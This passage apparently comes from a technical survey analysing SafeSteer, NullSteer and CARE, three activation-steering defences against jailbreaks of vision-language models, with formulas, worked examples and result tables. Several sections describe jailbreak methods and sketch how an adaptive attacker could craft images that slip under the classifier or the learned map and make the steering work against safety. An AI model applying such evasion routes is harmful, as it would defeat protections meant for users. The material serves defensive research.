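The factor $\gamma_{\text{amp}} > 1$ amplifies the first part, and $\gamma_{\text{sup}} \in [0, 1)$ damps the second.

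Suppose the collected vectors are (4, 1), (4, −1), (5, 1) and (5, −1). The first entries are all large and positive, while the second are small and cancel out, so the first singular direction is (1, 0). With $D$ = 1, a new raw vector (3, 2) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 2). If the two factors are 1.5 and 0.5, the refined vector is (4.5, 1), which is 13 degrees from the subspace, compared with 34 degrees for the raw vector.

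SafeSteer projects only the steering vector, not the activation $h$ that the model computes for the input. The subspace therefore helps to choose the steering direction but is not used to detect attacks. SafeSteer also divides the refined vector by its length before using it, so only the ratio between the two factors matters. Amplifying the projected part turns the vector toward the subspace without making the steering stronger.

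The subspace may be closer to an average than the criticism of earlier methods suggests. The four vectors in the example have a mean of (4.5, 0), which points along the first singular direction. The same will be roughly true of real data if the prefix shifts most inputs similarly, because the formula does not subtract the mean before the decomposition. The remaining directions would then represent the main ways inputs differ from the average.

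Zeng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with 1, 5, 10, 40, 100 and all directions. Using five gave both the lowest ASR and the highest MM-Vet score. They conclude that the first few directions hold the important safety concepts and the rest are mostly noise. But SVD ranks directions by size and does not use the labels "malicious" and "benign", so a large direction could equally be a change of tone that the prefix "As an AI assistant" causes in any answer. Repeating the procedure with a prefix unrelated to safety would help distinguish safety concepts from changes of tone.

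### Strength and sign

The classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the input is malicious. SafeSteer turns this into a strength α and shifts the activation by that multiple of its own length:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\text{init}}\,(2p-1), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{v_{\text{final}}}{\|v_{\text{final}}\|}$$

If α is positive, SafeSteer also starts the model's answer with the safety prefix. If α is negative, it omits the prefix and pushes the activation in the opposite direction, which is meant to make answers to harmless questions more informative. On LLaVA-1.5, SafeSteer worked best with $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ = 1.0 and steering applied near layer 15 for the first 30 tokens of the answer.

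At this setting, an input with $p$ = 0.9 has a strength of 0.8, and one with $p$ = 0.3 has a strength of −0.4. An activation of (6, 8) has length 10, and the refined vector from the example has a unit vector of about (0.98, 0.22). With $p$ = 0.9, the activation moves 8 units toward the safety direction, to (13.8, 9.7). With $p$ = 0.3, it moves 4 units the other way, to (2.1, 7.1).

If the second input is an attack the classifier misjudged, SafeSteer pushes the model away from safety. It also omits the prefix, so the model may be less safe than with no defence. ASTRA avoids this by setting negative cosines to zero. SafeSteer could do the same by using max(2$p$ − 1, 0), but it would lose whatever the reverse push adds to ordinary answers.

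Experiments on text models suggest that the danger is real. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy and openness. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made the models easier to attack. In five of the six models, the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect under one simple jailbreak.

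The reverse push is even closer to a method that Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested on three text models in *Steering Externalities*. They reversed a refusal vector to make the models more helpful. On one model, unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, but all three became more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their method steered every input, whereas SafeSteer reverses its vector only when $p$ is below 0.5, so SafeSteer's risk depends on how often attacks score below that threshold.

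The formula also steers harmless inputs, which steering methods usually aim to leave alone. SafeSteer pushes an input with $p$ = 0 in the reverse direction, using a vector of the same length as the input's own activation. The push is zero only at $p$ = 0.5, where the classifier is completely unsure.

### Results on three models

Zeng and colleagues took 40 questions about illegal activity from MM-SafetyBench and presented each in eight ways. One was the plain question with a blank image, and the other seven were jailbreaks. FigStep, the query-relevant images of MM-SafetyBench and HADES put harmful content into the image, while SI-Attack uses shuffled inputs. VAJM, by Qi and colleagues, optimises the image, and BAP and UMK optimise the text as well. The table gives ASR in percent.

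| Input | LLaVA-1.5, none | LLaVA-1.5, SafeSteer | MiniGPT-4, none | MiniGPT-4, SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-VL, none | Qwen2.5-VL, SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FigStep | 97.5 | 5.0 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| Query-relevant | 92.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| SI-Attack | 32.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| VAJM | 50.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
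| BAP | 40.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| UMK | 87.5 | 10.0 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 2.5 |
| HADES | 57.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Average | 62.8 | 5.9 | 23.8 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 3.8 |

SafeSteer never raised ASR, and it worked against both structured and optimised images. On MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, stopping UMK accounts for more than half of the total reduction, because few of the other attacks worked on these models without SafeSteer. With 40 questions, each successful attack adds 2.5 percentage points to ASR, and a measured ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

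SafeSteer also let through the smallest share of attacks on average, but its lead over the next best defence was large only on LLaVA-1.5. There, ETA, which has an external model evaluate answers and revises the unsafe ones, let through 20.0% of attacks. On Qwen2.5-VL, ETA let through 16 of 320 and SafeSteer 12. The other baseline besides ASTRA was SCANS, a steering method designed to reduce unnecessary refusals in text models. On Qwen2.5-VL, SCANS stopped none of the 40 UMK attacks but 278 of the other 280 attempts, so a good average can hide complete failure on one type of attack.

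Zeng and colleagues cite SafeSteer's low standard deviation across attacks as evidence that it generalises. But attack success rates cannot fall below zero, so any defence with a very low average rate will also have a small spread.

A second test used 150 questions from five other scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, each with three kinds of image. On LLaVA-1.5, ASR fell from 57.3% to 5.1%, and no scenario was above 8%. On MiniGPT-4, ASR fell from 22.9% to 5.1%, one fewer successful attack than with ETA. The protection therefore extends beyond illegal activity to subjects such as hate speech and fraud, at least for structured attacks.

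SafeSteer had little effect on ordinary use. MM-Vet scores rose from 28.1 to 29.8 on LLaVA-1.5 and fell by 0.3 points on MiniGPT-4 and 0.1 on Qwen2.5-VL. Because MM-Vet has 218 questions, the gain on LLaVA-1.5 amounts to fewer than four additional correct answers. GPT-4 grades the answers and gives slightly different scores each time, so Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) averaged five gradings in *MM-Vet*.

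Different teams' MM-Vet scores for the undefended model vary by more than SafeSteer's gain. Park and colleagues measured 30.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and *SafeSteer: A Decoding-level Defense Mechanism* (2026), which describes a different method with the same name, gives 31.0. Both are higher than the score Zeng and colleagues report with their defence. Zeng and colleagues' comparison supports the claim that SafeSteer does little damage to MM-Vet performance, but the evidence that it improves the model is weak.

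### How much the subspace contributes

Zeng and colleagues added the components to LLaVA-1.5 one at a time and repeated the 320 attempts.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | ASR, % | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 201 | 62.8 | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 68 | 21.2 | 9.2 |
| Prefix only where the classifier detects risk | 68 | 21.2 | 27.8 |
| Raw steering vector added | 43 | 13.4 | 28.0 |
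| Subspace added | 35 | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| Strength adjusted to risk | 19 | 5.9 | 29.8 |

The full defence stops 182 attacks that succeed without it. The prefix alone stops 133 of them, or 73%, and anyone could add this phrase to a model's answer without changing its activations. The raw vector stops another 25, the subspace 8 and the adjusted strength 16. The subspace, after which the approach is named, therefore accounts for about 4% of the reduction in successful attacks.

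Adding the subspace stopped 8 of the 43 attacks that were still succeeding, or 19%. The corresponding drop from 13.4% to 10.9% is well within the margin of error for two separate samples of 320. The comparison may be somewhat more precise than that because both rows use the same attempts, but those attempts rely on only 40 different questions. If Zeng and colleagues used these same questions to pick five dimensions, the result is also biased in the subspace's favour.

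The subspace had a more noticeable effect on MM-Vet, raising the score by 1.7 points. This gain would make sense if the classifier gives most MM-Vet questions a low $p$, because SafeSteer then steers them in reverse and a noisy vector could damage the answers. In that case, much of the subspace's benefit would be on harmless inputs.

The last row is harder to explain. The factor 2$p$ − 1 is never more than 1, so if the earlier rows steered at the full strength $\alpha_{\text{init}}$, adjusting the strength could only have weakened the steering on attacks. Yet the adjustment roughly halved the number of successful attacks. Perhaps the earlier rows used a lower strength, or perhaps full strength was too much for some inputs. Zeng and colleagues did find that strengths above 1.0 gave worse results on this model.

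The order in which they added the components also affects these shares. The prefix was added first, so its share includes every attack that either the prefix or the vector could have stopped. Testing the classifier and the refined vector without the prefix would give a fairer estimate of what steering can do alone.

### Training and speed

Zeng and colleagues call SafeSteer "training-free". This is true of the VLM, whose weights do not change, but they trained the classifier on labelled examples. A defender also has to collect raw vectors for the SVD and choose a layer, a strength and a number of tokens to steer. Each new model needs its own classifier and subspace.

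The claim that SafeSteer works in a single inference pass needs a similar qualification. The model generates only one answer, whereas ETA may evaluate and rewrite its answers. But SafeSteer needs activations with and without the prefix, and the classifier's result, before it can steer the first token. If the prefix comes after the query, as the formula suggests, a careful implementation could get both sets of activations from one pass over the input, because later text does not change the activations of earlier tokens.

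On harmless MM-Vet questions, LLaVA-1.5 took an average of 1.71 seconds per answer without a defence and 2.05 seconds with SafeSteer, an increase of 20%. It took 2.27 seconds with SCANS and 4.27 seconds with ETA. On plain harmful questions, SafeSteer cut the time from 4.26 to 2.42 seconds, probably because refusals are short.

### The classifier

Since the classifier determines the prefix, the strength and the sign, its errors matter more than in most steering defences. It is a small neural network that reads the last input token's activations from the model's last $K$ layers, joined into one long vector. Zeng and colleagues trained it with focal loss:

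$$\mathrm{FL} = -w\,(1-q)^{k}\log q$$

Here $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, $w$ balances the two classes and $k$ sets how strongly training favours difficult examples. With $k$ = 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 for an example at $q$ = 0.9 and by 0.25 for one at $q$ = 0.5.

They report an average AUROC above 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It depends only on the order of the scores, whereas SafeSteer also uses their values. If every attack scored 0.4 and every harmless input 0.1, the AUROC would be 1, yet SafeSteer would steer every attack away from safety. The ablation suggests this did not happen on LLaVA-1.5, because restricting the prefix to inputs the classifier flagged left the number of successful attacks at 68.

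The harmless examples in this test all came from MM-Vet, which Yu and colleagues designed to test abilities such as reading text in pictures, arithmetic and spatial awareness. A typical question asks what a girl in a photograph will write on the board. None of the examples resembles a question about how a poison works or a photograph of a weapon in a museum. A classifier could therefore separate MM-Vet from jailbreaks by subject, wording or type of image without recognising harmful intent.

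The malicious test examples may also have resembled the training data. Zeng and colleagues trained on some of JailBreakV-28K and tested on 300 other examples from it, as well as on their own eight input types. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *JailBreakV* that the collection pairs 20,000 text jailbreaks with images, some of them blank, and adds 8,000 attacks made with FigStep and query-relevant images. Two of the eight input types therefore use methods found in the collection. VAJM, BAP and UMK do not, so the AUROC of 0.993 to 0.999 on the eight types is some evidence that the classifier can recognise new attacks.

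Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that a high score of this kind can be misleading. They trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven text models. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets, but ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful requests from two other datasets. When they kept the form of harmful requests but made the content harmless, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread, the classifiers still flagged most of them. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

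*VLMShield* (2026) found signs of the same problem in VLMs, whose activations for two sets of text jailbreaks lay in different places although the intent was the same. But *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that was trained on plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks and reached an average AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on six unseen attacks against three VLMs. Activations can therefore contain a signal that carries over to new attacks.

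In SafeSteer, false alarms could do as much harm as missed attacks. In the ablation, adding the prefix to every input cut the MM-Vet score from 28.1 to 9.2. A harmless question with a high $p$ would get the prefix and also be steered toward refusal. Questions that only sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would test for false alarms directly, but MM-Vet contains none.

Zeng and colleagues refer to a test against adaptive attacks in an appendix, but its figures were not available. As with AutoSteer, an attacker could optimise an image to keep the classifier's score below 0.5. With SafeSteer, this would also remove the prefix and make the steering vector help the attacker. A useful test would measure how many such images score below 0.5 and compare their ASR on the defended and undefended models.

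## NullSteer and steering outside the benign subspace (March 2026)

SafeSteer pushes harmless inputs as well as attacks, so its effect on ordinary use depends on a classifier. NullSteer is meant to protect ordinary use by construction. In *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fit a matrix that computes a steering shift from each activation, constrained so that the shift is zero for activations collected from harmless inputs. The constraint comes from *AlphaSteer*, a defence for text models. Zhu and colleagues adapted it to VLMs, fitted the matrix to attack images made with ASTRA's recipe, and presented the work at CVPR in June 2026.

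### Directions that harmless inputs leave unused

The defender runs the model on harmless image-text pairs and collects the activations at one layer, the same layer that ASTRA uses for that model. These activations are the columns of a matrix $H_b$, and their span is the benign subspace. The null space contains every vector orthogonal to that span. If the shift depends only on the part of $h$ that lies in the null space, the collected activations are not shifted.

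An eigendecomposition finds the null space:

$$H_b H_b^{\top} = U \Lambda U^{\top}$$

For a unit eigenvector $u$, the eigenvalue equals

$$u^{\top}H_bH_b^{\top}u = \sum_i \big(u^{\top}h_{b,i}\big)^2$$

which is the total squared length of the benign activations along $u$. A near-zero eigenvalue therefore marks a direction that the harmless inputs hardly use. The defender puts the eigenvectors with near-zero eigenvalues into a matrix $\hat U$ and forms the projection $P$, which keeps the part of an activation along those directions and deletes the rest. A learned matrix $\Delta$ then turns what is left into a shift, and λ sets the strength:

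$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}, \qquad h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta P h$$

This also replaces ASTRA's separate centring step. The average of the collected activations lies in their span, so $P$ removes it (except for any part left by the near-zero cut-off), and only an input's displacement from that average can trigger steering.

Suppose activations have three entries and the two benign ones are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Then

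$$H_bH_b^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 & 0\\ 6 & 10 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 16, 4 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (0, 0, 1), so $P$ keeps the third entry and sets the other two to zero. A malicious activation (2, 2, 2) becomes $Ph$ = (0, 0, 2). If the shift that leads to refusal is (0, 4, 0), a matrix $\Delta$ that doubles the third entry and writes the result into the second will produce it. The table applies this matrix, with λ = 1, to some new inputs.

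| New input | $h$ | $Ph$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, inside the benign subspace | (5, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmless, slightly outside it | (3, 2, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Attack, inside the benign subspace | (6, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Attack, displaced the opposite way | (2, 2, −2) | (0, 0, −2) | (0, −4, 0) |

The last row follows because the shift is linear in the displacement. Reversing the displacement reverses the shift, so NullSteer pushes an attack on the far side of the benign subspace away from refusal. Its formula has no equivalent of ASTRA's cut-off at zero to prevent this.

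In NullSteer, the null-space projection $P$ acts on the input to $\Delta$, so it restricts which part of an activation can trigger steering but lets the resulting shift point in any direction. In the example, the shift (0, 4, 0) lies entirely inside the benign subspace. Zhu and colleagues describe NullSteer as restricting steering to directions orthogonal to benign activations, which is not quite what the formula does.

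### How far the guarantee reaches

The map is linear, so it gives zero for every weighted combination of the collected activations. For any other input, $\|Ph\|$ is the distance from the benign subspace, and the shift is at most λ times that distance times the largest factor by which $\Delta$ stretches a vector. New harmless inputs are therefore protected from steering only to the extent that their activations lie near the span of the collected ones.

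Even for the collected activations, the guarantee is exact only if every eigenvalue the defender treats as zero is actually zero. Otherwise, the activations have leftover components whose squared lengths add up to the sum of those eigenvalues. Even small leftovers can matter, because $\Delta$ and λ multiply them.

The guarantee's coverage also depends on the number of benign activations, $N_b$. Zhu and colleagues found that performance on ordinary tasks rose with $N_b$ and levelled off at about 8, which they call a moderate number of samples. They don't give a unit for the 8, and what the result means depends on the unit.

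Eight single activations span at most eight directions in a space of thousands. $P$ would then delete the shared centre and a few other directions, but leave nearly everything specific to a new harmless input unchanged. If the unit is thousands, $N_b$ exceeds the number of entries in an activation, and the benign activations will usually span the whole space. No exact null space then remains, so the method depends on the defender's threshold for "near-zero". With eight hundred, the subspace would be fairly broad and an exact null space would still exist, which is the reading most favourable to the theory. But the paper uses $H_bH_b^{\top}$ because it is much smaller than $H_b$, which is true only when $N_b$ is larger than the number of entries.

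Ordinary performance could survive even if the unit is a single activation, because the regression fits a matrix $\Delta$ that maps any direction orthogonal to the projected malicious activations to zero. With the 96 malicious samples the team used, $\Delta$ acts on a subspace of at most 96 dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has only about 15% of its length in a subspace of that size. The regression would therefore barely change most harmless inputs, even without a null-space constraint.

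More benign data also has a drawback, because the defence cannot detect an attack along any direction in the benign subspace. The team measured ordinary performance at different values of $N_b$. Measuring ASR at the same values would show how much protection each added direction removes.

If all of a harmless question's activations were inside the benign subspace, the steered model would give the same probabilities as the undefended one, and the two models' benchmark scores would differ only by chance. The table gives the scores on MM-Vet, MMBench and XSTest.

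| Model | Defence | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 19.4 | 35.9 | 87.6 |
| | ASTRA | 20.6 | 35.8 | 87.6 |
| | NullSteer | 21.1 | 36.3 | 87.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 32.6 | 72.9 | 98.0 |
| | ASTRA | 30.6 | 73.2 | 98.8 |
| | NullSteer | 31.2 | 73.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 49.1 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| | ASTRA | 48.7 | 78.7 | 74.0 |
| | NullSteer | 49.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 |

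NullSteer's scores stay within 2 points of the undefended model's, and none is below ASTRA's. The models choose words partly at random, so small differences are expected even without steering. LLaVA-1.5's loss of 1.4 points on MM-Vet could be due to chance or to questions that lie outside the benign subspace. These results support the claim that NullSteer lowers scores only slightly on common benchmarks, but they cannot confirm that it doesn't lower them at all. ASTRA does almost as well without NullSteer's guarantee.

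### Fitting the map to attacks

With $P$ fixed, the defender fits $\Delta$ to the malicious activations $H_m$ by minimising

$$\|\Delta P H_m - R\|^2 + \alpha\|\Delta P\|^2 + \beta\,\|\Delta P H_m - V\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Here α weights a penalty on large maps, and is not the steering strength it was in ASTRA. Each column of $R$ is the model's activation when it refuses a request that comes with the same attack image. Each column of $V$ is the change in activation when the defender masks the image's most influential tokens, $h(v) - h(\mathrm{Mask}(v))$, the same difference that ASTRA averages to get its harm direction.

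The objective has an exact solution. Write $X = PH_m$ and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero:

$$\Delta\big((1+\beta)XX^{\top} + \alpha P\big) = (R + \beta V)X^{\top}$$

$$\Delta^{*} = (R+\beta V)X^{\top}\big((1+\beta)XX^{\top} + \alpha P\big)^{+}$$

The superscript + stands for the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because $P$ makes the matrix singular. Zhu and colleagues print a different formula:

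$$\Delta^{*} = (R+\beta V)X^{\top}\big(XX^{\top} + (\alpha+\beta)P\big)^{+}$$

The difference arises in their supplement, where they merge the first and third terms of the objective into $\|\Delta X - (R + \beta V)\|^2$ and add β to the weight of the size penalty. The two original terms contain $\|\Delta X\|^2$ a total of $1+\beta$ times, but the merged term contains it only once. The supplement to the conference version repeats this step and states that the result agrees with the main paper.

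In the three-dimensional example, $X$ has length 2, so $XX^{\top}$ equals 4 along the direction of $X$. With α = β = 1, the correct solution shifts the malicious activation by 4/9 of $R+V$, while the printed one shifts it by 2/3. In general, the printed formula produces a larger shift than the objective requires along directions where $XX^{\top}$ exceeds 1, and a smaller one where it is below 1. The practical effect is probably modest, since the team chose λ by experiment and a different λ can compensate for a uniform change in scale. Still, the printed formula does not minimise the stated objective.

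The third term is a more serious problem because, as printed, it pulls the update toward the harmful directions that the paper says it suppresses. The term is a squared distance to $V$, so it is smallest when the shift equals $V$, which points from the masked image toward the attack. ASTRA subtracts this direction, while NullSteer's update adds the fitted shift. A suppressing term would be $\|\Delta PH_m + V\|^2$, which would put $R - \beta V$ in the solution. Both the main formula and the supplement have $R + \beta V$, so a misprint in a single line would not explain the sign.

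In the component test, the team fitted NullSteer on MiniGPT-4 with and without each target, then attacked it with images of unlimited strength. All figures except the MMBench score are percentages.

| Refusal term ($R$) | Harm term ($V$) | Toxicity | ASR | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30.65 | 34.55 | 35.90 |
| Yes | No | 3.58 | 8.36 | 36.00 |
| No | Yes | 4.02 | 8.57 | 36.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.89 | 7.32 | 36.25 |

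When the printed objective includes the harm term but no refusal term, its only target is $V$, so the update should push the model further into the attack. Wang and colleagues showed that pushing this same model along ASTRA's harm direction can make its output more toxic. Yet ASR here is 8.57%. Most likely, the code uses the opposite sign from the paper. The push may also be strong enough to disrupt the model's output regardless of direction, as Parekh and colleagues' random vector partly did. Running the same fit with $V$ negated would distinguish between these explanations.

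Taken literally, the columns of $R$ are whole activations, so a good fit adds λ times a complete refusal activation to $h$. To land on the refusal activation, the fit would need $R - H_m$ as its target, with λ = 1. Zhu and colleagues found the best balance at λ ≈ 5, where the added refusal activation would overwhelm whatever the attack had put in $h$, much as RAS does when its risk estimate reaches 1. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the refusal direction as a difference between averages, so they may have intended $R$ to hold differences too.

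The table gives little basis for ranking the components. They call the refusal term dominant, but it beats the harm term by only 0.2 points of ASR, a difference of less than one request out of 110. The first row is also puzzling because it lists the undefended model at 30.65% toxicity and 34.55% ASR, while their main results give 52.12% and 53.64% under the same attack. The 30.65% matches their toxicity score for ordinary photographs, and the ASR for those is 24.55%, which differs from 34.55% by one digit. The row may therefore describe the model without an attack, with one digit mistyped.

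Every fitted row includes the null-space projection $P$, so the test doesn't isolate the projection's effect. That would require a run that fits $\Delta$ without $P$. If ordinary performance stayed the same in that run, this would suggest that the regression preserves it and that the projection adds little on these benchmarks.

### Results against ASTRA

Zhu and colleagues repeated ASTRA's main test on the same three models, again building the defence for each attack strength from attacks of that strength. The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over the four strengths.

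| Model and measure | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, ASR | 48.6 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, ASR | 71.5 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ASR | 54.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| MiniGPT-4, toxicity | 48.8 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, toxicity | 52.8 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, toxicity | 84.8 | 34.8 | 31.5 |

NullSteer scored lower than ASTRA in all 24 comparisons, but its average ASR was only about 2 points lower, or two requests in 110. The abstract reports an average ASR reduction of "over 15%" on MiniGPT-4, which fits the relative drop from ASTRA's 11.7% to NullSteer's 9.8%. NullSteer's reduction from the undefended model is 39 points, but ASTRA had already achieved most of that.

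The undefended and ASTRA figures match those Wang and colleagues published, so the NullSteer team apparently reused them instead of rerunning ASTRA. A new run could easily differ by a couple of percentage points, because optimising an attack image gives a different result each time and MiniGPT-4 samples its answers at a high temperature. One of NullSteer's own rates, 7.62%, can't come from a single run of 110 requests, since eight successes would give 7.27% and nine would give 8.18%. It must be an average over repeated runs or come from a different number of requests. NullSteer led in all 24 comparisons, which suggests a small real advantage, but the comparisons are far from independent because they all use the same two sets of prompts and the same published baseline.

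On the jailbreak images, NullSteer lowered the perplexity of MiniGPT-4's answers from 3.95 without a defence to 2.58, while ASTRA raised it to 5.82. Stock apologies have low perplexity, so NullSteer may give users a recognisable refusal more often than ASTRA. NullSteer added less than half a millisecond per token on each model.

### Attacks it was not built on

For the unseen attacks, the team fitted NullSteer once per model, using jailbreak images at ε = 16/255, and reused ASTRA's tests. The table shows the average ASR (%) over the three kinds of structured image from MM-SafetyBench and over six attacks with optimised images.

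| Model | Attack | No defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Structured images | 33.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| | Optimised images | 76.2 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| | GCG | 58.2 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | Structured images | 40.0 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| | Optimised images | 77.8 | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| | GCG | 81.8 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Structured images | 32.1 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| | Optimised images | 81.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
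| | GCG | 92.7 | 14.6 | 13.5 |

NullSteer is within 3.3 points of ASTRA on all 30 results behind these averages, and does slightly worse on one, the written phrases on MiniGPT-4. The two methods also have the same weak spots. On Qwen2-VL, images that combine a written phrase with a picture succeed 38.5% of the time against NullSteer and 40% against ASTRA.

Zhu and colleagues conclude, much as Wang and colleagues did, that the learned directions capture what harmful behaviour has in common. The evidence is as mixed as it was for ASTRA, since the map stops most GCG attacks but only about a third of the structured attacks on Qwen2-VL. The formula suggests a reason. Even when an unseen attack is far outside the benign subspace, the map shifts it only where its displacement overlaps with those of the training attacks, which were all optimised images. ASTRA and NullSteer gate their steering in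 quite different ways but fail on the same attacks, so the attacks a defender trains on may matter more than the form of the gate.

### An attacker who knows the map

Zhu and colleagues report an adaptive test only for MiniGPT-4, again with an attacker who knows the whole defence. At ε = 64/255, 49.1% of the jailbreaks succeeded without a defence. With NullSteer, 13.6% succeeded when the attacker ignored the defence and 19.3% when the attacker adapted to it. NullSteer therefore kept about 84% of its protection at that strength, while ASTRA kept 81% on the same model, averaged over four strengths. Zhu and colleagues also report a lower jailbreak rate for NullSteer than for ASTRA at every strength.

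The NullSteer paper presents this as proof of stability in the hardest setting, but ASTRA also held up best on MiniGPT-4. NullSteer's other results closely follow ASTRA's, so it could well lose most of its protection against jailbreaks on Qwen2-VL, as ASTRA did.

To avoid being steered, an image has to elicit a harmful answer while $\Delta Ph$ stays near zero. Many directions of displacement keep it there, namely those inside the benign subspace or orthogonal to the 96 training attacks. An attacker can compute $\Delta Ph$ and its gradient directly and add the length of $\Delta Ph$ to the loss that PGD minimises. An image displaced in the opposite direction from the training attacks would work even better, because NullSteer would then push the model away from refusal. The team's PGD attack could in principle have found such images on MiniGPT-4, but an attack that deliberately starts from those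 directions, run on Qwen2-VL, would be a harder test.

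## CARE and projection onto safe subspaces for images and text (March 2026)

CARE mostly removes parts of an activation, whereas NullSteer adds a shift computed from the part that harmless inputs leave unused. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) look for directions along which activations vary much more among attacks than among harmless inputs. They find one set for images and another for text, and remove both from activations in the middle of the model. The team, from two Beijing universities and Huawei, presented CARE at CVPR 2026.

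### Locating the layers

Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which then processes each token separately. Causal mediation analysis tests which components matter for a behaviour by intervening on one at a time and measuring the change in output. Here the intervention switches off a component, and the measurement is attack success rate (ASR), as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

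Fu and colleagues first blocked whole layers, and ASR rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL or layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision. Within those layers, they then separately bypassed the FFN and replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones, so that attention could no longer select which tokens to draw on. On the physical-harm questions of MM-SafetyBench, the undefended Qwen2.5-VL had an ASR of 31% to 39%, depending on how the request was presented. According to the supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, bypassing the FFN raised this to between 51% and 59%, while making attention uniform raised it only to between 34% and 41%. CARE therefore intervenes on FFN outputs.

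Fu and colleagues describe these parts as causally responsible for unsafe behaviour, but switching them off made the models less safe, so the models need them to refuse. That is a good reason to intervene there, though it doesn't show that these layers contain a separate harmful component that one could delete. The abstract also mentions neurons, but the smallest unit in these experiments is a complete FFN or attention module.

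Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested individual neurons in ten VLMs. Removing about 88 neurons, less than 0.01% of the total, substantially reduced refusals. They also found that safety information from text is concentrated in about 5 directions, while that from images needs at least 50. This difference supports CARE's choice to handle images and text separately.

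The choice of layer matters less than Fu and colleagues suggest. When they applied CARE to Qwen2.5-VL, the mean ASR was 12.1% in the early layers, 11.5% in the middle layers and 13.8% in the late layers. On LLaVA-OneVision, it was 26.8%, 21.7% and 23.8%. The middle layers gave the lowest ASR on both models, but on Qwen2.5-VL it was only 0.6 points lower than in the early layers.

### Choosing the tokens

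CARE learns its directions from activations on malicious and benign inputs. The malicious inputs, all of which had drawn harmful answers, are jailbreak images from JailBreakV, adversarial samples based on AdvBench, and FigStep's pictures of text. The benign inputs are photographs from COCO, a large public image collection.

From each input, CARE keeps the highest-scoring eighth of the tokens. The score of image token $v_i$ depends on its distance to each text token $t_j$ in the prompt:

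$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|v_i - t_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad s_i = \sum_j \big(K_{ij} - \bar K_i\big)^2$$

$K_{ij}$ is near 1 for close tokens and near 0 for distant ones, and $\bar K_i$ is its average over the text. A token scores highly if it lies close to some words and far from others. Text tokens get a similar score from their distances to one another.

Unlike ASTRA's attribution, which measures how much each token raises the probability of compliance, CARE's score doesn't involve the answer. A token that shows a dog could score highly next to a question about dogs, so any link to harm has to come from the next step.

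### The eigenvalue problem

Let $C_m$ and $C_b$ be the covariance matrices of the malicious and benign activations. For a direction $u$, $u^{\top}C_m u$ measures how much the malicious activations vary along $u$. CARE looks for directions where this is large compared with the benign variation:

$$\max_u \frac{u^{\top} C_m u}{u^{\top} C_b u} \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u$$

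The equation on the right is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and λ is the ratio of the two variances. CARE keeps the 256 directions with the largest λ.

Suppose the malicious activations are (10, 3), (10, −3), (−10, 3) and (−10, −3), and the benign ones are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Then

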